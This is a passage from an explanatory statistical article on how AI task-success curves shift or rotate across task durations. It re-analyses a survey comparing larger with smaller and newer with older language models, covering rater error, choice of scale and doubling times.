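# Rotation and parallel shift in AI success curves: what each pattern says about where capability gains come from

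## Success curves and the two ways they can move

A success-duration curve shows how an AI system's chance of completing a task varies with the time the task takes a human. Researchers give a model many tasks of different lengths, record which ones it completes, and fit a smooth curve to the results. The curve usually slopes downward, because models complete a larger share of five-minute tasks than of five-hour ones. A better model has a higher curve, but the improvement may be larger at some task lengths than at others.

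In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech found two different movements in one body of data. They asked experienced workers to judge the answers of 41 language models to text-based tasks from the workers' own occupations. Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length. The researchers suggest, as one natural reading, that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine their parts, even if each part is itself a short task. If that is right, the way a curve moves gives some evidence of what produced the gain. How much evidence it gives depends on exactly what "the same amount" means, and the phrase has several meanings.

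### Task duration and log-odds

The time a task takes a person is used as a proxy for its difficulty, and it is separate from the time the AI takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from the Berkeley research non-profit METR.

Studies obtain the durations in different ways. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the method, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Their tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which file is a shell script, and one eight-hour task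 is to speed up a program for testing trades. Mertens and colleagues instead asked the workers who judged the answers how long the task would take.

The curve also depends on whose time the researchers measure. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make repairs to METR's own code than the people who maintained it. If contractors were slower by the same factor on every task, the whole curve would shift sideways and keep its slope. A factor that grew with task length would also change the slope.

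Analysts usually plot the log-odds, or logit, of success on the vertical axis instead of the success rate p. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, ln(p / (1 − p)). A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and log-odds of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to success rates of 73%, 88% and 95%. Equal increases in log-odds therefore add fewer percentage points as the success rate approaches 100%.

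The standard model of the curve is a straight line on these two axes:

logit p = a + b · log10(T)

Here T is the time a task takes a human. The level a is the log-odds of success when T is one unit of time, such as a minute or an hour. The slope b is the change in log-odds when T grows tenfold, and it is negative when longer tasks are harder. If we plot the success rate instead of the log-odds, the line becomes an S-shaped logistic curve.

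A point on this curve is an average over many tasks of similar length, so it is a poor predictor of success on any one of them. METR reports that GPT-5, for example, had an even-odds duration of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Parallel shifts and rotations

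The equation has only two numbers, a and b, so a curve can move in only a few ways. In a parallel shift, a rises and b stays the same, so log-odds improve equally at every duration. In an outward rotation, a rises and b becomes more negative, so the curve goes up and gets steeper, and short tasks gain most. In a flattening rotation, b moves toward zero and long tasks gain most.

In an invented example, an older model has a = 1 and b = −1, with T in hours. One successor has a = 1.8 and the same slope. Another has a = 1.8 and a slope of −1.4.

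| Human task duration | Older model | After a parallel shift | After an outward rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 73% | 86% | 86% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 69% | 60% |
| 100 hours | 27% | 45% | 27% |

The parallel shift adds 0.8 to the log-odds in every row. The rotation adds 1.2 at six minutes, 0.8 at one hour, 0.4 at ten hours and nothing at a hundred hours. The two successors would therefore look the same in a test that used only one-hour tasks.

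METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports flattening on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on VideoMME, a test of video understanding. As scores approached their ceiling, success depended less on item length, and the best models did only slightly worse on long items than on short ones.

### Testing for a rotation

Two fitted slopes will never agree to the last decimal, so analysts need a way to tell a real rotation from noise. They pool the results of both groups of models and add a marker G, equal to 0 for the older (or smaller) models and 1 for the newer (or larger) ones:

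logit p = a + b · log10(T) + c · G + d · G · log10(T)

For the first group, the last two terms are zero, which leaves the original line. For the second, the level is a + c and the slope is b + d, so c is the change in level, Δa, and d is the change in slope, Δb. The coefficient d on the interaction term, G · log10(T), therefore measures rotation. A value of zero means a parallel shift, and a negative value means that the second group's curve is steeper. Mertens and colleagues ran this regression for both of their comparisons and found that d was clearly negative for size and close to zero for release date.

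Questionnaire designers use the same equation to check whether an item behaves differently for two groups of people. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* describes a version in which a person's total score replaces log duration. The group coefficient tests for a uniform difference between the groups, and the interaction tests for a difference that varies with the score.

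A value of d far from zero, relative to its standard error, is evidence of rotation, but a value near zero is evidence of a parallel shift only if the standard error is small enough to rule out a meaningful rotation. A small, noisy study will appear to show parallel curves almost regardless of whether they are parallel. Pharmacologists use a stricter standard. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, which concerns a cancer drug, accepted two dose-response curves as parallel only after showing that the relevant parameters agreed within stated bounds. It calculated a relative potency only then, because a single ratio of doses describes two curves only if they are parallel.

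Some analyses assume that success curves shift in parallel instead of testing whether they do. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) use a baseline fit that gives all 26 AI systems the same slope. This is reasonable because the fit predicts unseen tasks better than separate slopes do on nearly every measure they tried. But a fit with a common slope cannot reveal a rotation, so its parallel curves are not evidence that none took place.

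Two curves with different slopes must cross somewhere. At the crossing the gain is zero, so Δa + Δb · log10(T) = 0, which gives

log10(T) = −Δa / Δb

In the invented example, the curves cross at 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, or 100 hours, as the last row of the table shows. According to the equation, the rotated successor does worse than the model it replaced on tasks longer than that. But if the longest task in the study takes ten hours, the crossing is an extrapolation, and it is safe to say only that the successor's advantage shrinks as tasks get longer.

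A rotation also has no single "gain in level", because Δa depends on the unit of time. In the example, measuring T in minutes instead of hours raises Δa from 0.8 to about 1.51, because a now refers to a one-minute task rather than a one-hour task. Δb and the crossing point stay the same (6,000 minutes is 100 hours). For a parallel shift, Δa is the same in any unit. A figure for the gain from a rotation is therefore meaningful only for a stated task duration.

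### Equal on which scale?

So far, "equal gains" has meant equal gains in log-odds. On more familiar scales, the same parallel shift looks very uneven.

A small rise in log-odds changes the success rate by roughly that rise multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the current success rate. This factor is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A rise of 0.1 thus adds about 2.5 percentage points at 50% but only about 0.1 points at 99%. In the table, the parallel shift raises log-odds equally at every task length, but it adds 6 percentage points at six minutes, 13 at one hour, 19 at ten hours and 18 at a hundred hours. A reader who looked only at percentages might well conclude that long tasks had gained most.

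The order reverses, and short tasks gain most, when we measure gains by the share of failures removed. The same shift removes 52% of failures on the six-minute tasks, 38% on the ten-hour tasks and 25% on the hundred-hour tasks.

The rotated successor's log-odds of success rise most on the six-minute tasks, but its largest gain in percentage points, 13, comes on the one-hour tasks. The older model already completed 88% of the six-minute tasks, which left little room for improvement.

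Psychologists have argued over this problem for decades. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) pointed out that a memory experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, while the theory concerns an underlying quantity, such as the quality of the stored information. Unless the theory specifies how one maps onto the other, an interaction in the probabilities may disappear or reverse in the underlying quantity. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan) illustrates the reversal with simulated data on a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. The programme helped remote workers more when the effect was measured in log-odds, but it cut quitting by only 3.4 percentage points among remote workers, compared with 13.9 among those on site.

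The exception, for Loftus, is an interaction in which the order flips, so that one group does better than the other under one condition and worse under a different one. No rescaling that preserves order can remove such a flip. So if two success curves cross within the range of tasks that researchers tested, the rotation appears on any sensible scale. If one curve stays higher throughout that range, the claim that short tasks gained most is about log-odds and may not hold on another scale.

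Rohrer and Arslan advise choosing the scale to suit the question and reporting more than one where several are defensible. A firm that wants to know how many more reports it can hand to a model needs percentage points. Log-odds are still a reasonable scale for describing how training changes the ability underlying the success rate, provided the logistic model is roughly right.

The horizontal axis raises a different problem. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between duration and difficulty to curve, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's 228 software tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. Relabelling this axis cannot make equal vertical gains unequal, since each task keeps its own gain, but the choice of axis can distort a straight-line fit. If the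 true relation has a flat stretch, a model whose successes and failures mix mostly inside that stretch may get a shallower fitted slope than a stronger model whose mixed results lie beyond it, even if every task gained the same amount.

### From curves to time horizons

Many published results report a time horizon instead of a curve. The horizon at success level q is the human task duration at which the fitted success rate equals q. Solving the logistic equation for it gives

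log10(T_q) = (logit q − a) / b

At 50% success the logit is zero, so the 50% horizon is 10^(a/|b|), where |b| is the slope without its minus sign. At 80% success the odds are four to one and the logit is ln 4, or 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 10^((a − 1.386)/|b|).

Two results follow. If a rises by Δa while b stays fixed, every horizon grows by the same factor, 10^(Δa/|b|), whatever the success level. And dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon makes a cancel:

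T80 / T50 = 10^(−1.386/|b|)

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends only on the slope. It stays constant under a parallel shift, rises toward 1 under an outward rotation and decreases when the curve flattens. Anyone with a series of 50% and 80% horizons can therefore check for rotation without seeing the curves. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, the fitted slope has not changed.

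In the invented example, the older model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. The parallel shift multiplies both by 6.3, to 63 hours and 2.6 hours. The rotation multiplies the 50% horizon by only 1.9, to 19 hours, but the 80% horizon by 4.8, to almost 2 hours. Comparing only the 50% horizons would therefore make the rotated model look far behind the shifted one, even though the two are fairly close at 80%.

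Because the slope is in the exponent, comparing horizons across studies can be misleading. An improvement of 0.5 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 62%, multiplies every horizon by 1.8 when the slope is −2. When the slope is −0.3, the same improvement multiplies every horizon by 46. Mertens and colleagues make this point about their own data, in which the curves are shallow. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates because an almost flat curve that barely moves can produce a very short doubling time.

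### Converting slopes

Published slopes come in at least three units. Mertens and colleagues state theirs per tenfold increase in duration, the unit used here. METR's comparison of domains states them per doubling, as do Nguyen and Fithian. A 2026 METR research note gives the 80% horizon as the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), which requires β to be the slope per natural-log unit, an increase in duration by a factor of 2.718. METR also writes its slopes as positive numbers and puts the minus sign in the equation.

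Multiplying a slope per tenfold by 0.301 gives the slope per doubling, and multiplying it by 0.434 gives the slope per natural-log unit. To convert back to a slope per tenfold, the factors are 3.32 for a slope per doubling and 2.30 for a natural-log slope. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, converts a slope per doubling to a natural-log slope by dividing by ln 2 (0.693), and writes the horizon ratio as 4^(−1/β), which is the formula above in different units.

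Confusing a slope per doubling with a slope per tenfold greatly changes the predicted gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In METR's comparison, the average steepness on its software tasks is roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is a slope of about −2.0 per tenfold increase. The ratio formula then makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured. Reading the 0.6 as a per-tenfold figure would give a gap of about 200-fold.

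## Larger against smaller models: gains concentrated on short tasks

Mertens and colleagues found the rotation by comparing 20 larger language models with 21 smaller ones. The difference in slope is modest but statistically clear. How much we can learn about the effect of size from it depends on how the researchers chose the tasks, measured their durations and judged the answers.

### How the survey worked

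The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 18,786 tasks by occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 tasks on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into six concrete scenarios, or instances, of up to about 150 words. A second round of GPT-5 checks removed instances that required more than a written answer or left out necessary information. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 instances.

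In one five-minute instance, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter must write three bills for a table of five, with happy-hour discounts and different taxes on food and alcohol. In a one-week instance, a training specialist designs a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. The median duration is 2.75 hours. A tenth of the ratings are for tasks of half an hour or less, and another tenth are for tasks of 25 hours or more.

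Five of the 41 models answered each instance, and all were given the same prompt and told to write at most 700 words. The models date from June 2023 to August 2025, so the results do not cover later models.

The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Raters had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater confirmed that the instance was realistic, scored all five answers and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers.

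Scores run from 1 to 9 and reflect how a hypothetical manager would see the answer. A 1 means the work has to start again from scratch. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. The main analysis counts 7 or more as success. Of 60,845 ratings, 60% reached 7, about 50% reached 8 and 27% reached 9. These ratings exclude about 43% of the initial data, which the researchers threw out and re-collected because of failed attention checks, implausible durations, repetitive scores and similar problems.

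For all models together, the fitted curve is

logit p = 1.017 − 0.269 · log10(T)

with T in minutes. The slope of −0.27 is very shallow. It implies a success rate of 68% on ten-minute tasks and 49% on tasks of 10,000 minutes, which is about 167 hours or four working weeks. A thousandfold increase in duration thus costs less than 20 percentage points.

Part of this small decline comes from differences between occupations. Comparing tasks only within the same occupation, and adjusting for the raters' backgrounds, shrank the slope to −0.17. In 11 of the 22 job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. METR (2026) similarly warns that its own method, time horizons, does not apply to every set of tasks.

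### The gap between large and small models

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Mertens and colleagues call a model large if it has more than 100 billion of them. Their regression gives these two curves, again with T in minutes:

Small models: logit p = 0.759 − 0.226 · log10(T)

Large models: logit p = 1.294 − 0.318 · log10(T)

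The interaction coefficient, which measures rotation, is −0.092 (standard error 0.024). It is almost four standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to −0.05.

| Human task duration | Small models | Large models | Gain in log-odds | Gain in percentage points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63.0% | 72.6% | 0.44 | 9.6 | 26% |
| 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | 52.0% | 58.4% | 0.26 | 6.4 | 13% |
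| 10,000 minutes (167 hours) | 46.4% | 50.5% | 0.17 | 4.2 | 8% |

Short tasks gain most on all three scales, so this rotation does not depend on using log-odds. The success rates all lie between 46% and 73%, where log-odds and percentage points roughly agree. The last row needs some caution, since 98% of the ratings are for tasks between about 6 minutes and 120 hours.

The same pattern appears when success requires a higher score. If success means a score of 8 or more, the interaction is −0.078 (standard error 0.023), and the large models lead by about 10, 6 and 4 percentage points at the three durations in the table. If only a 9 counts as success, the interaction is −0.072 (0.027) and the lead is about 7, 4 and 2 points.

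Mertens and colleagues reported an interaction of −0.096 (standard error 0.045) in an earlier version of the study, from April 2026, which had 17,205 ratings. Their coefficients imply leads of about 10, 7 and 5 points. The two versions share data, so the second does not independently replicate the first. Still, the estimate hardly changed when the sample more than tripled, and its standard error fell by almost half.

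With the July coefficients, the two curves cross at 0.535 / 0.092 = 5.8 on the logarithmic axis, or about 650,000 minutes, which is more than five years of work at 2,000 hours a year. With the April coefficients, they cross at about 1.1 million minutes, or nine working years. Both are far beyond the tasks in the survey, so the fitted curve for large models is higher at every observed length. The crossing is also very sensitive to small changes in the slopes. If the gap at the median task stays the same and the interaction moves by one standard error in either direction, the crossing ranges from about one working year to about a hundred.

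### Is the difference due to size?

Large models in the survey tend to be newer than small ones, with 14 of the 20 large models dating from 2025 compared with 11 of the 21 small ones. The researchers therefore added a marker for models released in 2025 and its interaction with duration. The size interaction became slightly stronger, at −0.097 (0.024), so the rotation does not come from differences in release date, at least as this before-and-after marker measures them.

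The control reduces the large models' overall lead. Among models from 2023 and 2024, the fitted lead is about 9 percentage points on 10-minute tasks, 5 points on 1,000-minute tasks and 2 points on 10,000-minute tasks. Larger models clearly did better on short tasks, but their advantage on the longest ones is uncertain, because a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the 2-point lead less than two standard errors from zero.

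The grouping involves some guesswork. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, and 21 of the 41 models are closed. The researchers used estimates to place 13 of these in the large group and eight in the small one. They counted OpenAI's o4-mini as large, for example, and its GPT-5-mini as small. Random mistakes would make the two groups more alike and so tend to hide a rotation. It would be a more serious problem if the size estimates were based partly on performance, because the comparison would then be partly between strong and weak models.

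Total parameter count is also only one measure of size. Some models use a small part of their network for each token, or piece of text. GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion of its parameters at a time and counts as large, while Llama 3.1 70B uses all 70 billion and counts as small. If the number of parameters used per token matters more than the total, some models are in the wrong group.

Large and small models differ in other ways too, including their developers, training data and later fine-tuning. In April, Mertens and colleagues suggested two possible explanations, that models need extra training on long tasks and that large and small models have different patterns of release and performance. They omitted the second from the July text, but the evidence does not rule it out. A comparison within one family would hold more of these differences constant. The survey includes Llama 3.1 at 8, 70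 and 405 billion parameters, for instance, but three models would give a much noisier estimate than 41.

Occupation is another possible confounder. In the survey, tasks average 20 hours in computing and mathematics but 1.3 hours in healthcare support. If larger models have a greater advantage in occupations with short tasks, the pooled curves will rotate even if length itself has no effect. The published size regressions include duration, size and release period, but they don't let the advantage of larger models vary by occupation.

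Mixing models within each group is less of a concern. Pooling models of very different ability flattens a fitted curve, and the small group ranges from a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini. But when the researchers gave each of the 41 models its own level, the overall slope changed only from −0.24 to −0.25, which is much too small a change to account for the difference between −0.23 and −0.32.

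The standard errors account for workers rating several answers each, but not for the small number of models. They therefore understate the uncertainty about whether another set of large and small models would show the same rotation.

### Errors in the estimated durations

Nobody timed the tasks, and random errors in the raters' estimates would make the curve look flatter than it is. Some tasks that really take an hour end up among the ten-hour tasks, and the reverse, so each stretch of the horizontal axis contains a mixture of true lengths. Statisticians call this attenuation. If the errors are unrelated to the true durations, the slope shrinks by roughly this factor:

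variance of true log duration / variance of reported log duration

Mertens and colleagues tested whether attenuation could explain why their slope is much shallower than the −1.08 they obtained from METR's software tasks. They took the survey's durations as correct, simulated successes and failures with a slope of −1.08, added random errors to the durations and fitted the curve again. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5. With errors that large, half of two-hour tasks would have estimates below 22 minutes or above 11 hours. The researchers call errors of this size implausible and conclude that duration error is unlikely to explain the flat slope, though they accept that it may have flattened the curve somewhat.

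This test makes the survey look more robust to rater error than it is, because the reported durations already contain whatever errors the raters made. The true durations must therefore be less spread out than the reported ones, so smaller errors can produce the same flattening. The 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.5 and 25 hours suggest a standard deviation of about 0.66 on the log10 scale. Errors would have to make up three quarters of the reported variance to shrink a slope of −1.08 to a quarter of its size. If the errors are bell-shaped, the median error would be about 2.4-fold, rather than 5.5-fold.

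An error of that size is plausible. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a language model's estimates of how long coding work would take with 34 estimates by METR staff. The two usually agreed only to within a factor of two or three. Both are estimates, so the comparison only loosely indicates how far either was from the true time.

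A better comparison comes from 1,000 software tasks examined by the AI company Anthropic. Developers had estimated how long each task would take and then recorded the time they spent. The correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and recorded times was 0.67. Under the assumptions above, the attenuation factor is the square of this correlation, or about 0.45. If the survey's raters were about as accurate as these developers, the true slope would be around −0.6. Errors in estimated duration could therefore explain much of the difference from −1.08, but probably not all of it.

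Raters may also overestimate consistently, but this matters less because overestimating every task by the same factor would leave the slope unchanged. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in fields such as banking, consulting and law, experts estimated that a sample of 96 tasks would take an average of 1.70 hours each. Other experts who carried out the tasks took an average of 1.37 hours.

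Raters in the main survey estimated task durations after reading the answers, and a short, fluent answer might have made a task look quicker than it is. The results show little sign of this, since the slope was −0.262 when raters estimated durations before reading the answers and −0.270 when they did so afterwards.

None of this is likely to have produced the rotation. A rater gave one duration per instance, and it applied to all five answers, from both large and small models. Errors in the durations should therefore shrink both slopes, and the difference between them, by about the same factor. If that factor is 0.45, the true slopes are about −0.5 for small models and −0.7 for large ones, and the true rotation is about twice the measured one.

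### Strict and lenient raters

Even on one-minute tasks, the fitted success rate of large models is only 78%. Some raters may be reluctant to accept any answer without edits. If so, success rates have a ceiling well below 100%, which makes the curve look flatter by limiting the success rate on short tasks.

A ceiling of this kind would hide part of the rotation by making the advantage of large models on short tasks look smaller than it is. If one rater in five rejected everything, success could never exceed 80%. Among the remaining raters, the gain from size would be 0.98 in log-odds on 10-minute tasks and 0.22 on 10,000-minute tasks, compared with 0.44 and 0.17 in the table.

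Lenient raters are a greater threat to the result. If they pass many bad answers, success rates have a floor, which compresses differences on long tasks, where both groups of models fail most often. If raters accepted 40% of the answers that a perfect judge would reject, the corrected gains in log-odds would be 0.65, 0.57 and 0.58 at the three durations, which is almost a parallel shift.

Raters are most likely to be lenient on long tasks, because the faults are harder to see. When one model's restaurant bills charged $6 for half a plate of calamari that should have cost $3, the rater noticed the factual errors. But the faults in a weak leadership programme might show only after a company had run it for months.

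Rater leniency could explain much of the rotation, but it would have to be severe to explain all of it. A false-acceptance rate of 40% is high, and at 30% a good part of the rotation remains, with gains of 0.56 on the shortest of the three durations and 0.31 on the longest. Under the strictest definition of success, small models earn a 9 on only about 19% of 10,000-minute tasks, so raters cannot be giving that score to bad answers more often than that. With a false-acceptance rate of 15% under this definition, the gain still falls from 0.53 on 10-minute tasks to 0.39 on 10,000-minute tasks.

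Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that a finished answer may be an imperfect guide to how well a model did the task. They expect the resulting noise to weaken the curve's fit without biasing it much. Careless raters do not seem to explain the flat slope, since it was −0.267 among raters who passed every attention check and −0.272 among those who failed one.

The order of the answers could also have affected the size comparison, if large models tended to appear in particular positions and raters preferred earlier or later answers. Until early February 2026, raters saw the five answers in a fixed order. The slope in those data is −0.36, compared with −0.24 after the researchers began to randomise the order. But fixed-order ratings made up three quarters of the April data and only a fifth of the July data, and the size interaction barely changed between them. This suggests that the order did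 not create the rotation.

### Seven hundred words for a week's work

The tasks at the long end of the curve take people a long time, but the models had to produce only a short text. Answers were limited to 700 words, and the prompt that generated the instances required that a good response fit on three pages. One four-hour instance requires a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, which leaves about 60 to 70 words per slide.

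In the week-long leadership instance, the respondent has to describe the programme's design and how to evaluate it. A training specialist might spend the week interviewing managers, checking costs with the finance department and revising drafts. The model receives the budget, staff turnover and other constraints in the prompt and writes one answer. It doesn't open files, run programs or have to recover from a mistake it made several steps earlier.

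Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this design leaves out work with files and software and repeated exchanges with other people, but they note that raters confirmed each instance as realistic and representative of the job. They say the word limit probably did not constrain most answers, since 84% were shorter than 600 words. If the limit did hurt answers to long tasks, it would have lowered success there and made the curve steeper, the opposite of what they found.

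This reply addresses the quality of the answers, but not the number of dependent steps in the tasks. A task can take a person a week because it has many steps, each depending on the last, while a 700-word outline of the same project may need only a few. The slope could therefore be flat because the long tasks were not much harder for a model than the short ones, even if they would take a person much longer.

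The 700-word limit could also contribute to the rotation. A complete answer to a five-minute task fits within it, and a better model can get every detail right. On a week-long task, both models can give only an outline, so the stronger model has less opportunity to produce a better answer. The large models' lead would then narrow with task length even if they were much better at carrying out the whole project. The survey gives good evidence that larger models had a smaller advantage in short written answers to long tasks, but little evidence about their advantage when a model must do all the work itself.

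## Newer against older models: similar gains at every task length

When Mertens and colleagues split the same 41 models by release date instead of size, the two curves came out almost parallel. Sixteen of the models date from 2023 or 2024, and 25 date from 2025. With T in minutes, the July 2026 regression gives:

Older models: logit p = 0.801 − 0.275 · log10(T)

Newer models: logit p = 1.157 − 0.269 · log10(T)

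Rounded, the slopes are −0.28 and −0.27. The newer curve is higher and, if anything, very slightly flatter.

| Human task duration | Older models | Newer models | Gain in log-odds | Gain in percentage points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 62.9% | 70.8% | 0.36 | 8.0 | 22% |
| 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | 49.4% | 58.7% | 0.37 | 9.3 | 18% |
| 10,000 minutes (167 hours) | 42.6% | 52.0% | 0.38 | 9.4 | 16% |

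The result is similar when success requires a higher score. The slopes differ by 0.008 (standard error 0.025) if success means a score of 8 or more, and by 0.014 (0.030) if only a 9 counts. All but a few job families also improved by similar amounts.

Because newer models in the survey are more often large, some of their lead could come from their size. The regression that includes both size and release period separates the two, and gives these gains in log-odds:

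| Human task duration | Large instead of small | Newer instead of older |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 minutes | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Model size makes more difference than release date on ten-minute tasks, but on the longest tasks a 2025 release date makes about four times as much difference as a large parameter count. The regression has no term for the interaction between size and release period, so the estimated effect of size is the same in both periods.

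### How precise is the parallel finding?

In the April version, Mertens and colleagues' estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable rotation between older and newer models. They reported a difference in slope of 0.003 with a standard error of 0.046, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.087 to 0.093. The rotation they found for model size was −0.096, just outside that interval, so the April data were compatible with newer models steepening the curve almost as much as larger models did.

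In July the difference was 0.006 with a standard error of 0.025, and the interval narrowed to about −0.043 to 0.055. This interval excludes a rotation as large as the −0.092 found for size, and barely excludes one half as large.

The interval still allows the gains to be somewhat uneven. If the gain at the median task length of 2.75 hours stays at 0.37, newer models gain 0.42 on 10-minute tasks and 0.29 on 10,000-minute tasks at the lower end of the interval. At the upper end, they gain 0.30 and 0.47. So "parallel" here allows the gain on the longest tasks to be anywhere from about a third smaller to about half larger than the gain on 10-minute tasks. With the April figures, the gains at the lower end would have been 0.42 and 0.16, almost the same pattern as for size.

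Mertens and colleagues show that the size rotation differs clearly from zero and that the vintage rotation does not. This doesn't establish that the two differ from each other, and they don't report a test of that difference. The published coefficients allow a rough check. In the July regression with both variables, the slope changes are −0.097 for size (standard error 0.024) and 0.028 for vintage (0.026), a difference of 0.125. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, the standard error of this difference is 0.035, which puts it 3.5 standard errors from zero. The researchers don't publish the correlation, but the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, here 0.050, so the difference is at least 2.5 standard errors from zero.

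The same calculation for April gives a difference of 1.8 standard errors if the estimates are uncorrelated and 1.3 in the worst case. So the claim that size and vintage moved the curve in different ways had weak support in April and has fairly good support now. The support is weaker at the strictest standard, a score of 9, where the July difference is 2.6 standard errors if the estimates are uncorrelated and 1.8 in the worst case.

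As in the size comparison, the standard errors do not account for the small number of models. A different choice of 16 older and 25 newer models might have produced some rotation. Mistral Medium also changed groups, from the older models in April to the newer ones in July.

### Would rater errors change the pattern?

Errors in the estimated task durations would shrink the rotation between smaller and larger models and the rotation between older and newer models alike, so they cannot explain why the two differ. Grading errors are harder to rule out, because they shrink gains more at some success rates than at others.

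If raters accepted 30% of the answers that a perfect judge would reject, the corrected gains for newer models would be 0.46 on 10-minute tasks, 0.59 on 1,000-minute tasks and 0.74 on 10,000-minute tasks. The parallel shift would then be a flattening rotation, in which long tasks gained most. If one rater in five rejected everything, the corrected gains would instead be larger on short tasks, at 0.75 on 10-minute tasks and 0.49 on 10,000-minute tasks.

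The gains from newer models may therefore not be exactly equal at every task length. The difference between the newer-model and larger-model patterns is more robust, because the same lenient raters would affect both comparisons. At a false-acceptance rate of 30%, larger models would still gain less on long tasks than on short ones (0.31 against 0.56), while newer models would gain more on long tasks.

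### Release date as a trend

The before-and-after comparison treats a model from January 2025 like one from August 2025. Mertens and colleagues also ran a second regression that uses the release date itself:

logit p = α + β · log10(T) + δ · R

Here R is the number of years between the start of 2023 and the model's release, α is the starting level, and δ is the yearly gain in log-odds. They fitted it to 31,596 ratings of frontier models, meaning the best performers in each quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The July estimates are:

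logit p = 0.438 − 0.308 · log10(T) + 0.411 · R

A frontier model released a year later has log-odds of success about 0.41 higher, with a standard error of 0.020, so progress in level is very well established. The standard error for the slope is 0.021.

This equation assumes a parallel shift. The researchers tested that assumption by adding the product of R and log10(T), whose coefficient measures how much the slope changes each year. The estimate was 0.027 with a standard error of 0.031, which is not a significant change, so they kept the simpler equation.

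This check is less precise than the before-and-after comparison, with a 95% interval of −0.034 to 0.088 per year. Over two years, the slope could have steepened by up to 0.07 or flattened by up to 0.18, more than half its size. In April the coefficient had the opposite sign, at −0.032 (0.052). Separate regressions for each quarter, which let the slope vary freely, gave results that were noisier but broadly similar to those from the pooled equation.

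Mertens and colleagues use the simpler equation to project that frontier models will succeed on 88% to 97% of the survey's tasks by 2030, depending on task length. The projection assumes that the yearly gain continues and the slope stays fixed. They regard it as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow.

### Why the doubling time is so short

The same regression gives two measures of how fast models are improving, and they seem hard to reconcile. The length of task that frontier models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, or 22-fold per year. But the failure rate on tasks of a given length takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

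Both figures follow from the yearly gain of 0.41. On tasks that take a person 24 hours, the fitted success rate is about 57% for a frontier model released at the end of 2024 and 67% for one released a year later. This improvement is substantial but much smaller than the 22-fold growth in the time horizon, which is so large because the curve is almost flat. With a slope of −2, which is typical of METR's software tasks, the same yearly gain would double the time horizon about every 18 months.

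In the revision between April and July, the doubling time fell from 3.8 to 2.7 months. About two thirds of that fall came from the slope flattening from −0.39 to −0.31. The estimated yearly gain rose only from 0.37 to 0.41, a much smaller acceleration than the doubling time suggests. The halving time of the failure rate also changed much less, from 2.4–3.2 years to 2.2–2.8.

At the strictest standard, a score of 9, the doubling time drops to 1.6 months, but the time for the failure rate to halve rises to between 3.2 and 4.5 years. Only the doubling time supports Mertens and colleagues' description of progress as even faster at the higher standards. The halving is slow partly because a given rise in log-odds removes a smaller share of failures when most answers fail.

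Errors in the raters' duration estimates also shorten the estimated doubling time, because they flatten the curve without much affecting the yearly gain. If they shrank the slope to 0.45 of its true value, the rough figure suggested by developers' estimates of their own work, the true doubling time would be about 6 months, but the yearly gain in success rates would be almost the same. Success rates at stated durations are therefore the better measure of progress in this survey, and Mertens and colleagues also recommend them. They attribute their doubling time, which is at the fast end of published estimates, partly to the shallow curve.

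### What changed along with the date

A release date has no effect of its own. It stands in for everything that developers changed between one model and the next, including:

- the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes
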